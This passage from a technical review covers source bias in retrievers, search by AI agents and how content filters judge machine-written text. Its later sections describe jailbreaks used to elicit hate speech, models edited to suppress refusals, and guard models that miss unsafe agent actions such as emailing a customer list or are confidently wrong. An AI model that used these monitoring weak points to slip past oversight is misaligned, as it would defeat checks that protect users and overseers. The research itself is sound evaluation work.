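The rewrites in Cocktail are mostly shorter than the originals, and neural retrievers tend to favour short passages. To check whether length explained the preference for the rewrites, Huang and colleagues had a Qwen model write new versions that were 3% to 45% longer than the human passages.

The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels still favoured the machine version in 64 of 70 combinations, but their average preference shrank from −0.105 to −0.047. Length therefore doesn't explain the direction of the preference but may explain much of its size. The new rewrites were longer than the originals, so at equal length the preference probably lies between the two values. Switching from Llama 2 to Qwen may also have changed the result, although the five retrievers still favoured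 the machine version in all 25 combinations tested with a larger Qwen model.

#### When labels teach the opposite

Training a retriever on relevance labels doesn't always make it prefer machine text. Xion and Nejdl trained four retrievers on the human version of NQ320K, and all four came to prefer human text on that collection, by 32.6% to 96.4%. Training on SciFact gave mixed results. Retrievers trained on machine rewrites usually preferred machine text, but one still preferred human passages on NQ320K.

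Huang and colleagues found almost the opposite for a retriever trained only on Natural Questions. It ranked machine text higher on all 14 collections, with an average of −0.263 and a value of −0.106 on Natural Questions itself.

The studies don't settle this conflict. Xion and Nejdl trained and tested on the same collection, so their retrievers may have learned to favour the human passages they were trained on. The two sets of retrievers may also have been trained on different negatives. If the negatives are as polished as the relevant passages, training on the labels is less likely to teach the retriever to favour polish. Training on relevance labels is therefore a warning sign, but a developer still needs to test the retriever.

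### The dispute over perplexity

Perplexity is the most contested explanation for source bias. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Perplexity-Trap* that the bias arises because neural retrievers score predictable text higher.

Researchers had Llama 2 rewrite passages at several temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words, so lower temperatures give more predictable text. As the temperature fell, average perplexity fell and the average scores from the ranker ANCE rose. The correlation between the two was stronger than −0.8 on all three collections. Llama 2 wrote every version, so the difference between human and machine authorship can't explain the pattern, and human annotators found only small differences in quality between temperatures. But the correlation is between averages for a few temperatures, and such correlations can be far stronger than those between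 individual passages. Changing the temperature also changes more than perplexity, for example how often rare words appear.

Wang and colleagues estimated the effect of perplexity in two steps. They predicted each passage's perplexity from its source alone, human or machine, and measured how the retriever's score changed with the predicted value. The machine passages were rewrites of the human ones and should have the same meaning, so this should remove the influence of meaning. The estimated effect was negative in 16 of 18 combinations of retriever and collection, and statistically significant in 10.

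This method can't separate perplexity from other differences between the sources. There are only two sources, so the predicted perplexity has only two values, and the estimate is the gap in scores divided by the gap in perplexity. If rewrites score 0.3 higher and have a perplexity 5 points lower, the estimated effect is −0.06 per point. It would still be −0.06 if perplexity had no effect on the retriever's scores and the rewrites scored higher because they were shorter.

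Xion and Nejdl tested individual pairs instead. They measured perplexity with the retriever's own network, by reattaching the part of BERT that predicts words, and checked how often the version with lower perplexity also had the higher relevance score. If perplexity drove the scores, this should happen in well over half of the pairs. For Contriever on SciFact, it happened in 42.2% of pairs before MS MARCO training and 46.1% afterwards. The results for E5 and for NQ320K were also near or below 50%.

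They conclude that perplexity doesn't explain source bias. But their test took the word-predicting part from the original BERT, while further training had changed the rest of the network. The combination may predict words badly, and a noisy measure of perplexity would push the agreement towards 50% even if predictability mattered.

Huang and colleagues measured perplexity with Llama 3, a separate model, and compared it with retrieval scores for about 57.6 million query-passage pairs. The correlations for the five retrievers ranged from −0.033 to −0.021. They were statistically significant, as almost any correlation would be with so many pairs, but perplexity accounted for at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores.

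The researchers take this as evidence that perplexity is one of the artifacts retrievers learn. The weak correlation doesn't rule that out, because most of the variation comes from whether a passage is about the query. Two versions of the same passage are equally relevant, so even a small effect of perplexity could decide which ranks higher. But the figures would also fit if perplexity were only correlated with the real cause.

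The two 2026 papers agree that training creates or strengthens the preference, which contradicts Wang and colleagues' claim that it is inherent in retrievers built on pretrained language models. They disagree about whether perplexity is part of what retrievers learn in training. Wang and colleagues designed a correction to remove the effect of perplexity from the scores. When Huang and colleagues applied it to five retrievers on five collections, about 65% of the preference remained on average. Perplexity, or something that goes with it, probably accounts for part of source bias, but most of it seems to come from other differences.

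### Keyword rankers and image search

Keyword rankers score a passage by the query words it contains. BM25, the most widely used, gives rare words more weight, adds less for each further repetition of a word and adjusts for passage length. It doesn't train on relevance labels, so it can't learn the shortcut described above.

Huang and colleagues (2025) tested BM25 and three other keyword rankers on eight collections with Llama 3 rewrites. They also had GPT-4 rephrase the queries. The table shows BM25's preference across the top 200 results for five of the collections, on a scale from −1 (machine) to +1 (human).

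| Collection | Queries by people | Queries rephrased by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| ANTIQUE (forum answers) | +0.366 | +0.014 |
| MS MARCO (web search) | +0.346 | +0.194 |
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | +0.157 | +0.055 |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | +0.118 | −0.016 |
| SCIDOCS (scientific papers) | +0.042 | −0.035 |

When people wrote the queries, all four rankers favoured human passages on every collection, although one of these preferences was too small to be significant. Rephrasing the queries reduced the preference in every case and sometimes reversed it. Word choice probably explains the preference. Llama 3 often replaced "important" with "significant" and "mostly" with "typically", so a person's query shares more words with a human passage than with its rewrite.

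The researchers also give a mathematical argument. One of the rankers scores a passage by how probable the query's words are under the passage's word frequencies. Its average score for a collection satisfies

average score ≤ −KL(P_Q ‖ P_D) + Σ P_Q(w) ln P_Q(w)

where P_Q and P_D are the word frequencies in the queries and the documents. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two match and grows as they differ. The last term depends only on the queries, so the upper limit is highest for documents whose words best match them.

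A higher limit doesn't guarantee a higher score, and the proof assumes that queries and documents are independent, which isn't true of a query and its relevant passage. The measurements are stronger evidence. Across the collections and both kinds of query, the rankers' preference had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with how much better the human passages matched the queries. A developer can therefore estimate which source a keyword ranker will favour by comparing word frequencies, but needs to repeat the comparison if the queries change.

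Source bias also appears outside text. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Relevance Bias*, found that models that search for images from a text description tend to rank AI-generated images above real ones. Xion and Nejdl cite a similar finding for videos.

### What rewritten passages cannot show about the web

Comparing a human passage with a machine rewrite is fair because both have the same content, but most machine text on the web is not a rewrite of this kind. An article about heaters written by a chatbot has its own selection of facts, some of which may be wrong. Whether a ranker puts that article above a better human one depends on its content as well as its wording, and tests with rewrites measure only the effect of wording.

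Each human passage in a mixed collection also has a machine rewrite that is about equally relevant, so a small preference for one style can change the order. On the web, the nearest competitor usually says something different, and a large gap in relevance may outweigh the preference. The tests may therefore overstate how often source bias changes what a searcher sees first.

ΔNDSR@5 also depends on the share of machine text in the index. Half the text in the test collections is machine-written, so a ranker with no preference scores about zero. In an index where 24% of passages are machine-written, a neutral ranker would score about 0.76 − 0.24, or +0.52. A developer who found +0.40 in that index might conclude that the ranker favours human text, when it actually ranks machine text higher than a neutral ranker would.

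Rewrites may also exaggerate how much machine wording differs from human wording. The 2025 study by Huang and colleagues included 26,900 answers that ChatGPT had written directly in response to questions. Their vocabulary differed from that of human answers in the same direction as the rewrites did. But the difference in how steeply word frequency falls from the most common word to the 2,000th was smaller than in seven of the eight rewritten collections. ChatGPT wrote the answers and Llama 3 wrote the rewrites, which may explain some of this.

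The relevance labels are another weak point. Huang and colleagues checked 200 pairs of originals and rewrites per collection by hand and found that the rewrites preserved the meaning, but a check of that size can miss rare errors. If a rewrite drops the one date a query asks about, it still keeps its "relevant" label, so a ranker that correctly moves it down would appear to prefer human text.

A developer can test a ranker under more realistic conditions by collecting passages it returns for real queries, identifying their source as far as possible, and having people judge their relevance without knowing who wrote them. If human and machine passages matched for length, topic and relevance rating still rank differently, the ranker is biased in a way that affects results from its own index.

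## Search engines queried by AI agents

Search engines now receive machine-written queries as well as machine-written documents. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps and can use tools such as a search engine. If someone asks an agent which heater to buy, it writes its own queries, reads the results and often searches again. Developers tuned most rankers on queries and clicks from people, so an agent's queries may differ from those a ranker was validated on, even if people wrote every document in the index.

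### How agents' queries differ

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations donated by 613 users of four chatbots, along with the searches the chatbots ran. Among prompts that led to a search, the median number of queries per prompt ranged from 2 on Claude to 4 on Grok, and some prompts led to far more than 10.

| Platform | Average queries per prompt | Average results per query | How it sent queries |
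|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.07 | 14.1 | Several at once |
| Claude | 1.80 | 9.2 | One at a time |
| Grok | 4.55 | 9.0 | Several at once |
| DeepSeek | 2.63 | 5.5 | Several at once |

These habits depend on the product as well as the model. In a test that sent 1,000 of the prompts directly to models from the same companies, without the chatbot apps, only OpenAI's GPT-5.3 sent several queries at once. It ran searches for 140 of the prompts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran searches for 825. A customer who switched between these two models could therefore change the number of prompts that lead to a search about sixfold.

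Almost all the chatbots' queries had fewer than 10 to 15 terms. They were shorter than most of the prompts, but longer than the 2 to 4 terms that Amani and colleagues give for people's queries, citing a 2009 study. The difference in length between agents' and people's queries depends on which human queries are compared. In *A Picture of Agentic Search*, Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026) had small open agents answer questions from three public collections. On MS MARCO, the agents' queries were about as long as the original questions. Query length will change less for a ranker trained on full questions than for one trained on short keyword queries.

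The largest log comes from DeepResearchGym, a search service for research agents. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) grouped the log's 14.44 million requests from the second half of 2025 into 3.97 million sessions. About 48% of sessions contained a single query, compared with 78% in logs of human web search. Of the longer sessions, 90% ended within ten queries, and 89% of the gaps between queries were under a minute.

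A language model labeled how each query in a sample differed from the one before. In 37% of cases the agent moved to another aspect of the topic, in 32% it repeated the query almost word for word, in 22% it narrowed the query and in 9% it broadened it. In fact-finding sessions, near-repeats made up 43% of steps by the ninth step.

Later queries also depend on earlier results. On average, 54% of the new words in a query had appeared in documents already returned in that session. Steps with no new words count as zero, which lowers the average. For narrowing steps, the figure was 78%. The logs don't include the agents' instructions, so a word might have come from the user rather than the results. But if agents pick up words from what they retrieve, a ranker's results influence the queries it receives later, and a bad result can lead to a worse query.

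### Vocabulary, caching and volume

Pezzuti and colleagues found spelling mistakes in about 16% of human questions and 5% of agents' queries, so spelling correction mostly adds delay for agents. Words such as "how" and "where" were 25% to 50% rarer in the agents' queries, so a classifier that uses them to guess what a searcher wants would lose some of its evidence. The agents' vocabulary was also more repetitive, probably in part because an agent sends several queries about one question.

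Search engines save work by caching the results of a query and reusing them when the same query comes again. On one collection, people repeated an exact query within a session 12% of the time and agents 5%. The lower rate for agents is consistent with the many near-repeats in the DeepResearchGym logs, because a query with one word changed is no longer an exact repeat. An exact-match cache misses these queries, but a semantic cache, which reuses results for queries with similar meanings, would catch more of them.

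Reusing results may not help the agent, though. *ITER* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 26,482 agent runs released with *Learning to Retrieve from Agent Trajectories* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2026). All ten results of the first search were new to the agent, but on average only 7.6 were new in the second search and 3.9 from the eighth search onward. More than half of the documents an agent opened came back in a later search, often in first place. Each repeat uses up some of the limited amount of text the model can process.

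Query volume is also harder to predict. According to research that Pezzuti and colleagues cite, people typically abandon an unsatisfying search after two or three reformulations, but one of the agents they tested sent 186 queries about one question. Their agents used models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, and one rarely searched at all, so the exact figures may not apply to commercial agents.

### The loss of click signals

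Web search engines have long inferred relevance from which results people click, which they skip and how long they stay on a page, as *Navigation-Informed Embeddings* (2026) describes. They have to correct for position because people click higher results more often regardless of quality. Agents usually receive the text of the results directly, so Ning and colleagues had no clicks in their logs and could not tell which results the agents had found useful.

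Opened documents are a possible substitute, but agents open few of them. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, gave six agents the same search tool and 830 difficult questions. The agents ran a median of 14 to 33 searches per question but opened a median of only 1 to 3 documents, since they could often answer from the excerpts in the result list.

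Citations are also an unreliable signal of relevance. In the donated conversations that Amani and colleagues studied, chatbots cited between 1.8% (Grok) and 34.1% (DeepSeek) of search results. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of the claims in answers were supported by a search result that the answer didn't cite. Treating every uncited result as irrelevant would therefore give a ranker many wrong training labels.

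### Keyword search against dense retrieval

*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) is a benchmark for testing rankers with agents as users. It has 830 questions that take many searches to answer, a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, and labels showing which documents contain the evidence for each answer. Because the collection is fixed, researchers can change the ranker while keeping everything else the same. A language model judges whether the agent's final answer is correct.

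Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI*, rescored the benchmark's published runs and compared them with their own search agent, Pi-Serini, which uses only the keyword ranker BM25. The dense retriever in the table is Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

| Model | Search setup | Correct answers | Evidence documents shown to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | BM25, published run | 50.8% | 56.6% |
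| o3 | Dense retriever, published run | 66.3% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 | BM25, published run | 58.3% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5 | Dense retriever, published run | 73.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5 | BM25, Pi-Serini | 74.6% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | BM25, Pi-Serini | 83.1% | 73.6% |

In the published runs, the dense retriever was about 15 points ahead of BM25 with both models. Pi-Serini closed that gap for GPT-5 by changing how the agent used BM25. Each search retrieved up to 1,000 documents instead of 5, and the agent could page through the list and open individual documents.

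The researchers also changed BM25's two settings, k₁ and b. k₁ controls how much further repetitions of a word add to a document's score, and b controls how strongly the score is adjusted for document length. The defaults (k₁ = 0.9, b = 0.4) suit short passages, but documents in this collection average about 5,200 words. On 100 of the questions, with GPT-5.4 as the agent, raising k₁ to 25 and b to 1 increased accuracy from 64% to 82%.

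Hsu and colleagues conclude that BM25 can be sufficient when it is well configured and paired with a capable model. Their results show that the earlier BM25 scores were too low, but not that BM25 is as good as dense retrieval, because the researchers never ran a dense retriever inside Pi-Serini, where it might also have improved. They also chose the BM25 settings using questions from the benchmark itself, which may have slightly inflated the results.

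### Retrievers trained on agents' searches

Zhou and colleagues trained a dense retriever, LRAT, on records of agents' work. They treated documents that an agent opened as possible positives and those it passed over as negatives. They also gave a document more weight if the agent wrote more reasoning after reading it.

Chen and colleagues argue that a document's usefulness also depends on what the agent has already read. To train their retriever, ITER, they had the agent Tongyi-DeepResearch answer 10,000 questions with each of four rankers, and kept the 20,893 runs that ended in a correct answer. For each search, the positives were documents that the agent opened next and a second model judged useful based on the agent's reasoning. The negatives included useful documents from earlier searches, which got three times the standard weight because the agent no longer needed them. Negatives that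 the agent never opened got 0.3 times the standard weight, since they might have been useful.

Besides the current query, ITER's input includes the original question, the earlier queries and the agent's reasoning before the search. The researchers used Tongyi-DeepResearch as the agent throughout and compared ITER with other rankers on BrowseComp-Plus and on InfoSeek-Eval, which has 300 questions and 11.2 million short Wikipedia passages.

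| Ranker | Correct, InfoSeek-Eval | Correct, BrowseComp-Plus | Evidence documents found, BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.3% | 31.1% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, no agent training | 58.0% | 32.4% | 47.9% |
| LRAT | 72.0% | 43.7% | 59.6% |
| ITER | 78.7% | 49.2% | 66.1% |

BM25 came close to the best result on short passages but was the worst ranker on long documents. Its settings may partly explain this, given how much tuning helped in Pi-Serini. On InfoSeek-Eval, however, the untrained dense retriever scored 19 points below BM25.

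Training on agent data helped on both benchmarks, and ITER's extra input mattered most on InfoSeek-Eval. With only the current query as input, ITER scored 72.0% there, the same as LRAT. On BrowseComp-Plus, removing the negatives that the agent had already used cut ITER's score from 49.2% to 43.5%. ITER also beat LRAT with five agents that were not used in its training. Across all six agents, the average gain was about 5 points on each benchmark.

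In *Agentic-R*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent and its retriever in turn. They trained the agent with a fixed retriever, then used the new agent's searches to train the retriever. They report gains on seven question-answering benchmarks with several agents.

These methods need records that many search companies don't have. A company that runs only the search engine receives the queries, but may never see the agent's reasoning or learn whether its answer was right.

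### Whether a strong agent makes up for a weak ranker

An agent can rewrite its query until the ranker returns what it needs. If strong agents did this well enough, the ranker's test score would be a weak predictor of the quality of the final answers.

Better queries get more out of the same ranker. The six agents that Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested all used Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which returned five results per query. Depending on the agent, they found an average of 52.0% to 78.7% of the documents that contained the answer, and their accuracy ranged from 38.0% to 74.1%. The most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, ran a median of 14 searches per question, while the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, ran 33 and repeated itself more often. Unsuccessful runs were about two to three times as long as successful ones, so running more searches is weak evidence that an agent is making up for poor results.

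The agents rarely answered correctly unless the ranker gave them a document containing the answer. On 366 questions, some agents retrieved such a document and others didn't. Those that did were right 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues conclude that failures to find evidence come from the queries rather than the retriever, because every agent used the same retriever. That explains the differences between agents, but it doesn't show how many failures a better retriever would have prevented. The published BrowseComp-Plus runs suggest it would have prevented many. GPT-5 made slightly more searches with BM25 than with the dense retriever (23.2 against 21.7 per question) but scored 14.7 points lower. The weaker o3 scored 15.5 points lower with BM25, so the stronger model barely narrowed the gap.

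Small differences in a ranker's score are a much weaker guide to the agent's accuracy. With Tongyi-DeepResearch as the agent, AgentIR, another retriever trained for agents, found 72.4% of the evidence documents on BrowseComp-Plus, and a version of ITER of the same size found 65.1%. The agent's accuracy was nearly the same, at 50.4% with AgentIR and 51.2% with ITER.

A ranker's score can also count documents that the agent never looks at. When Hsu and colleagues raised the number of results per search from 5 to 1,000, the share of evidence documents in the lists rose from 70.5% to 95.8%, but the share that the agent saw never exceeded 74.7%. In Pi-Serini, Claude Opus 4.7 answered more questions correctly than Claude Haiku 4.5 (69.8% versus 54.8%), although its searches returned less of the evidence (81.2% versus 94.1%).

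A developer choosing between two rankers should run the whole agent with each one, keeping the model, instructions, tools and time limit the same. Replaying logged queries is cheaper, but the agent would have seen different results and written different queries with another ranker. Both runs use the same questions, so the developer can compare them with a paired test. If the two rankers lead to different outcomes on 20% of the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions, the test can detect a difference of about 4 percentage points. A full run in Pi-Serini cost between $29 and $292, depending on the model.

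## Content filters that read model output

A content filter that misjudges machine-written text either blocks harmless text or lets harmful text through. Most of the evidence concerns false-news detectors, classifiers of toxic or hateful language, and guard models. In all three groups, some filters mainly block too much and others mainly let too much through, sometimes on the same text.

### False-news detectors

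The ten detectors that Su and colleagues trained tended to label machine-written stories false whether or not they were true. On the celebrity news, they correctly labelled 80% to 93% of human-written true stories, but only 24% to 58% of ChatGPT's paraphrases of true stories. Two of the researchers rated samples of the paraphrases about as readable and credible as the originals, so poor paraphrasing probably doesn't explain the drop.

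The team also tested political news, with 97 false stories of each kind and 194 true ones. All ten detectors again did worse on the paraphrases. RoBERTa-Large labelled 74% of the paraphrased true stories false, which was only about 5 points worse than on the human-written true stories, but it labelled 70% of those false too. The small gap could suggest that this detector handles machine text well, when it barely works on either kind.

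Most of the measured style features differed between the machine-written and human-written false stories, so the detectors could use many signs of machine authorship. The training data originally contained no machine-written true stories, and adding true stories paraphrased by a machine removed most of the bias.

*Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025) tested 17 detectors on human-written false stories that a model had paraphrased, which Su and colleagues didn't do. The paraphrasing models were GPT, Llama and Pegasus, an older Google model. The detectors generally had more trouble with the paraphrases than with the originals, and Pegasus's paraphrases were the hardest to detect. On one dataset, all 17 scored highest on the human-written stories. On LIAR, a collection of short political statements, the results varied by detector. BERT and similar models scored lower on human-written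 statements than on GPT or Llama paraphrases, while two older kinds of neural network did badly on GPT and Pegasus paraphrases.

A fake-news detector that has learned to associate machine style with falsehood will flag a true story polished by a model. A detector that relies on the wording of human-written false stories can miss one that has been paraphrased, because the paraphrase can remove that wording. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) cites research in which models rewrote false stories in the style of reputable outlets, and the F1 of leading detectors fell by up to 38%. A news site whose contributors polish their drafts with a chatbot could see more false alarms or more misses, depending on how it trained its detector.

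### Toxicity classifiers and chatbot conversations

People on social media mostly state their views, while people using a chatbot ask questions and give instructions. Lin and colleagues measured how much this difference affects a toxicity classifier. They trained RoBERTa-base on six existing toxicity datasets and on half of ToxicChat, their collection of chatbot prompts, and tested each version on prompts from the other half. The table gives some of the results.

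| Training data | Flags that were right | Toxic prompts caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw (online comments) | 57.1% | 19.0% | 28.4 |
| ToxiGen (statements written by GPT-3) | 20.4% | 61.3% | 30.5 |
| RealToxicPrompts (sentences from the web) | 36.9% | 67.5% | 47.7 |
| ConvAbuse (conversations with earlier chatbots) | 59.5% | 46.7% | 51.6 |
| All six existing datasets | 50.2% | 37.2% | 42.7 |
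| ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 72.1 |

ConvAbuse, whose format is closest to ToxicChat's, transferred best, although its F1 varied considerably between training runs. Combining all six datasets did worse than using ConvAbuse alone, so adding data from other settings didn't make up for the mismatch.

The classifiers also made different kinds of errors on the same prompts. The version trained on online comments missed four out of five toxic prompts. The one trained on GPT-3's statements caught most of them, but four out of five of its flags were wrong. Ready-made filters varied even more. OpenAI's moderation service caught 11.7% of the toxic prompts, and 84.3% of its flags were correct. HateBERT, a model trained on abusive online posts, caught 77.3%, but only 6.3% of its flags were correct.

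All these prompts came from people. In one further experiment, the classifier received the chatbot's replies instead, and its F1 was 63.3, compared with 72.1 for the prompts and 72.6 for both together. But the labels described the prompts, so a polite refusal of a toxic request counted as toxic. The experiment therefore measured how well the classifier could identify toxic prompts from the replies, not how well it could filter toxic replies.

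### Hate-speech detectors on human and model text

*HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested filters on text written by six language models. The researchers gave the models simple prompts about 34 identity groups, half asking for negative statements and half for positive or neutral ones. They also repeated the prompts with two jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get around a model's safeguards. Removing refusals left 7,838 texts. Two people labelled each text and a third settled disagreements, which resulted in 3,641 texts labelled as hateful.

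The researchers ran eight detectors on these texts and on comments that people had posted on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Becker and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with the original texts and their own thresholds. The table shows F1 scores from both studies.

| Detector | Model text, 2025 | Human text, 2025 | Model text, 2026 | Human text, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.821 | 0.679 | 0.819 | 0.484 |
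| OpenAI moderation (newer version in 2026) | 0.852 | 0.632 | 0.838 | 0.520 |
| Detoxify (original) | 0.782 | 0.595 | 0.802 | 0.581 |
| Detoxify (unbiased) | 0.730 | 0.543 | 0.811 | 0.593 |
| LFTW | 0.825 | 0.660 | 0.818 | 0.549 |
| TweetHate | 0.864 | 0.742 | 0.844 | 0.663 |
| HSBERT | 0.785 | 0.548 | 0.793 | 0.578 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.755 | 0.558 | 0.722 | 0.472 |

Every detector scored higher on model text in both studies, by 0.12 to 0.24 in the first and 0.18 to 0.34 in the second. The comparison isn't fair enough to show that hate speech is easier to detect when a model writes it.

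#### Different texts and different labellers

The human comments, which were not matched to the model texts, came from many people on three websites, while the model texts came from six prompts repeated across groups, models and jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues deliberately kept the prompts simple and describe the test as a best case for the detectors. A model asked directly for a negative statement about a group will often write a blunt one, while a person's comment may depend on slang or on an earlier post. Different annotators had labelled the human comments for an earlier project, so a borderline text might have received a different label in each set.

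Models may also repeat themselves when they write abuse. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) used altered versions of Llama 3 and Qwen to turn neutral sentences into toxic ones, and the models used a small, repetitive set of insults. A detector that recognises those insults would do well on such text. Similarly, in *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), accuracy at detecting toxicity was 20% higher on text from GPT-3 than on human text. That comparison has the same weakness, because the GPT-3 texts came from a separate dataset, ToxiGen.

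#### The share of hateful texts

F1 changes with the share of hateful texts even if the detector's error rates stay the same. If c is the share of hateful texts that it catches, f its false alarm rate and h the share of texts that are hateful, then

F1 = 2ch / (ch + f(1 − h) + h)

Across all the model texts, Becker and colleagues' results imply that Perspective flags about 87% of hateful texts (c) and 23% of the others (f). With these rates, the formula gives an F1 of 0.89 for the GPT-3.5 texts, of which 72% were hateful, and 0.70 for the texts from OPT, a Meta model, of which only 27% were hateful. The reported F1 scores are 0.933 and 0.593, so the share of hateful texts alone could account for more than half of the difference between the two models.

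A low share of hateful comments could also lower the scores on human comments. Perspective's F1 would fall to 0.48, its score on human text in the replication, if its error rates stayed the same and about one comment in nine were hateful. Its error rates on the human comments may well be higher, but readers can't tell this from F1 without knowing the share of hateful comments. Reporting miss and false alarm rates separately would avoid the problem.

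The two studies also seem to calculate F1 differently. Shen and colleagues say they average it over the hateful and harmless classes. Becker and colleagues' overall scores almost all match the F1 for the hateful class alone, calculated from the precision and recall they publish. This may explain part of the difference between the two studies' scores, including the replication's higher results on GPT-3.5.

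#### Thresholds and model-supplied labels

Becker and colleagues set each detector's threshold to maximise its F1. If they did this on the model texts, the thresholds would suit those texts better than the human ones. Their results for texts about gay people may reflect such a mismatch. Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts in this group and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, such as a comment by someone who was glad to be gay. Each identity group had at most 324 texts in the original model-written set and 486 in an extended set that the team generated, so some of the 595 flagged texts must have been human comments. The team blames its thresholds for the problem, which disappeared when it used the original study's results.

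GPT-5-mini labelled the extended set, which includes text from newer models. Its labels matched human labels on 87.6% of a sample of 900 texts, and most of its errors were harmless texts labelled hateful. OpenAI's moderation model had the best results on that set, and Becker and colleagues suspect this is because OpenAI made both the labeller and the detector. The table's comparison of human and model text is unaffected because it uses the original texts and their human labels.

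The table shows only that detectors trained mostly on human text can catch much of the blunt hate speech that models write on request. It is still unknown whether they would do better or worse on a machine version of a human comment than on the original. Finding out would require a paired test with new labels for each version.

### Guard models on reasoning traces

Developers train many guard models on model answers as well as people's prompts, but models now produce other kinds of text. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. The trace can contain harmful instructions even if the answer is a refusal. When one model was asked how to hide mace from airport security, its trace described ways to do so, and the model then declined to help.

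In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guard models on prompts, traces and final answers. They gave 1,993 English and Chinese prompts to four reasoning models, two of them edited to suppress refusals, and kept 5,000 combinations of prompt, trace and answer. Three other models labelled every text as safe or unsafe by majority vote. The table gives F1 scores for some of the guards.

| Guard model | Prompts | Reasoning traces | Final answers |
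|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | 86.4 | 59.6 | 69.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 66.5 | 50.7 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 88.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 |
| PolyGuard (8B) | 91.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 49.4 | 53.9 | 50.4 |
| Average of all 18 | 75.8 | 66.3 | 70.5 |

Fourteen of the 18 guards did best on prompts, next best on answers and worst on traces, but the advantage on prompts is hard to interpret. The unsafe prompts came from a collection of safety tests and the safe ones from real conversations, so a guard could partly tell them apart by style. The share of unsafe texts was also higher for prompts (57%) than for traces (46%) and answers (45%), so a guard that flagged everything would score 73 on prompts, 63 on traces and 62 on answers.

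Traces and answers make a better comparison, since the same models wrote both in response to the same prompts, and nearly equal shares of each are unsafe. The gap between them averages about 4 points, but it depends on the guard. It is 10 points for WildGuard and only 2 for YuFeng-XGuard.

A trace may be harder to judge because it can describe a harmful method and then reject it. A guard that has learned to treat refusals as safe might let the whole trace through. For the same reason, the three labelling models could disagree more often about traces than about answers, which may make the labels less reliable. People reviewed a text only when no model in the majority had supplied a verifiable quotation as evidence. If the labels for traces contain more mistakes, every guard's score on traces would be too low.

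### From chat to records of agents' actions

The drop from chat to agents' actions is far larger. A trajectory is a record of an agent's work, including the user's request, the agent's tool calls and their results. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested guards on ATBench, a collection of agent trajectories, and on PolicyGuardBench, where the task is to judge whether an agent broke a stated policy.

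| Model | Trained mainly for | F1 on ATBench | F1 on PolicyGuardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | Prompts and answers | 9.8 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | Prompts and answers | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Prompts and answers | 7.3 | 59.5 |
| AgentDoG (4B) | Agent trajectories | 71.1 | 60.6 |
| PolicyGuard (4B) | Policy violations | 7.1 | 87.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | General use | 66.5 | 81.8 |

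The smallest Qwen3Guard scored between 65.5 and 86.0 on eight tests with prompts and answers, but 9.8 on ATBench. A guard that flagged every ATBench trajectory would score higher than 9.8 if even 6% of them were unsafe, so Qwen3Guard probably labelled nearly all the trajectories safe.

Its confidence scores did not reveal this. Expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 2 to 9 points on the chat tests and 49 points on ATBench. Many companies send a guard's uncertain cases to a person or a stronger model, but this does not catch mistakes the guard is confident about.

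These guards had already learned from model-written answers, so machine authorship alone can't explain the failure. An unsafe action may contain no unsafe language. For example, a tool call that emails a customer list to an outside address looks harmless unless the guard takes into account who asked for it and what they were allowed to receive. Trajectories also contain tool logs, which look very different from a conversation.

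Training on one kind of agent record didn't prepare a guard for another. PolicyGuard had the best score on its own benchmark and one of the worst on ATBench. Similarly, *StepGuard* (2026) reports that AgentDoG, a guard trained to judge whole trajectories, did better than its base model at that task but worse at judging single steps.

A chat guard's results also depend on how researchers present the trajectory to it. *AgentDoG* (2026) describes splitting the trajectory into turns, giving each turn to the guard and counting the whole trajectory as unsafe if the guard flags any exchange between the user and the agent. False alarms add up under this rule. If a guard wrongly flagged 2% of safe exchanges (an invented rate) and its errors were independent, it would flag about a third of safe trajectories with 20 exchanges. The rule can also miss harm that becomes visible only when several steps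 are read together. Giving the guard the whole trajectory at once avoids this, but makes the input much longer than a typical chat message.

Each of these three papers presents its own guard, which gives its authors a reason to choose tests that older guards do badly on. The ATBench and AgentDoG teams also share several researchers, so AgentDoG may have had an advantage on ATBench. But the chat guards scored so low on ATBench that such choices are unlikely to explain all of the drop, and StepGuard's evaluation also found that guards designed for text content generally did poorly on agent-safety tests.

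### What sets the direction of the error

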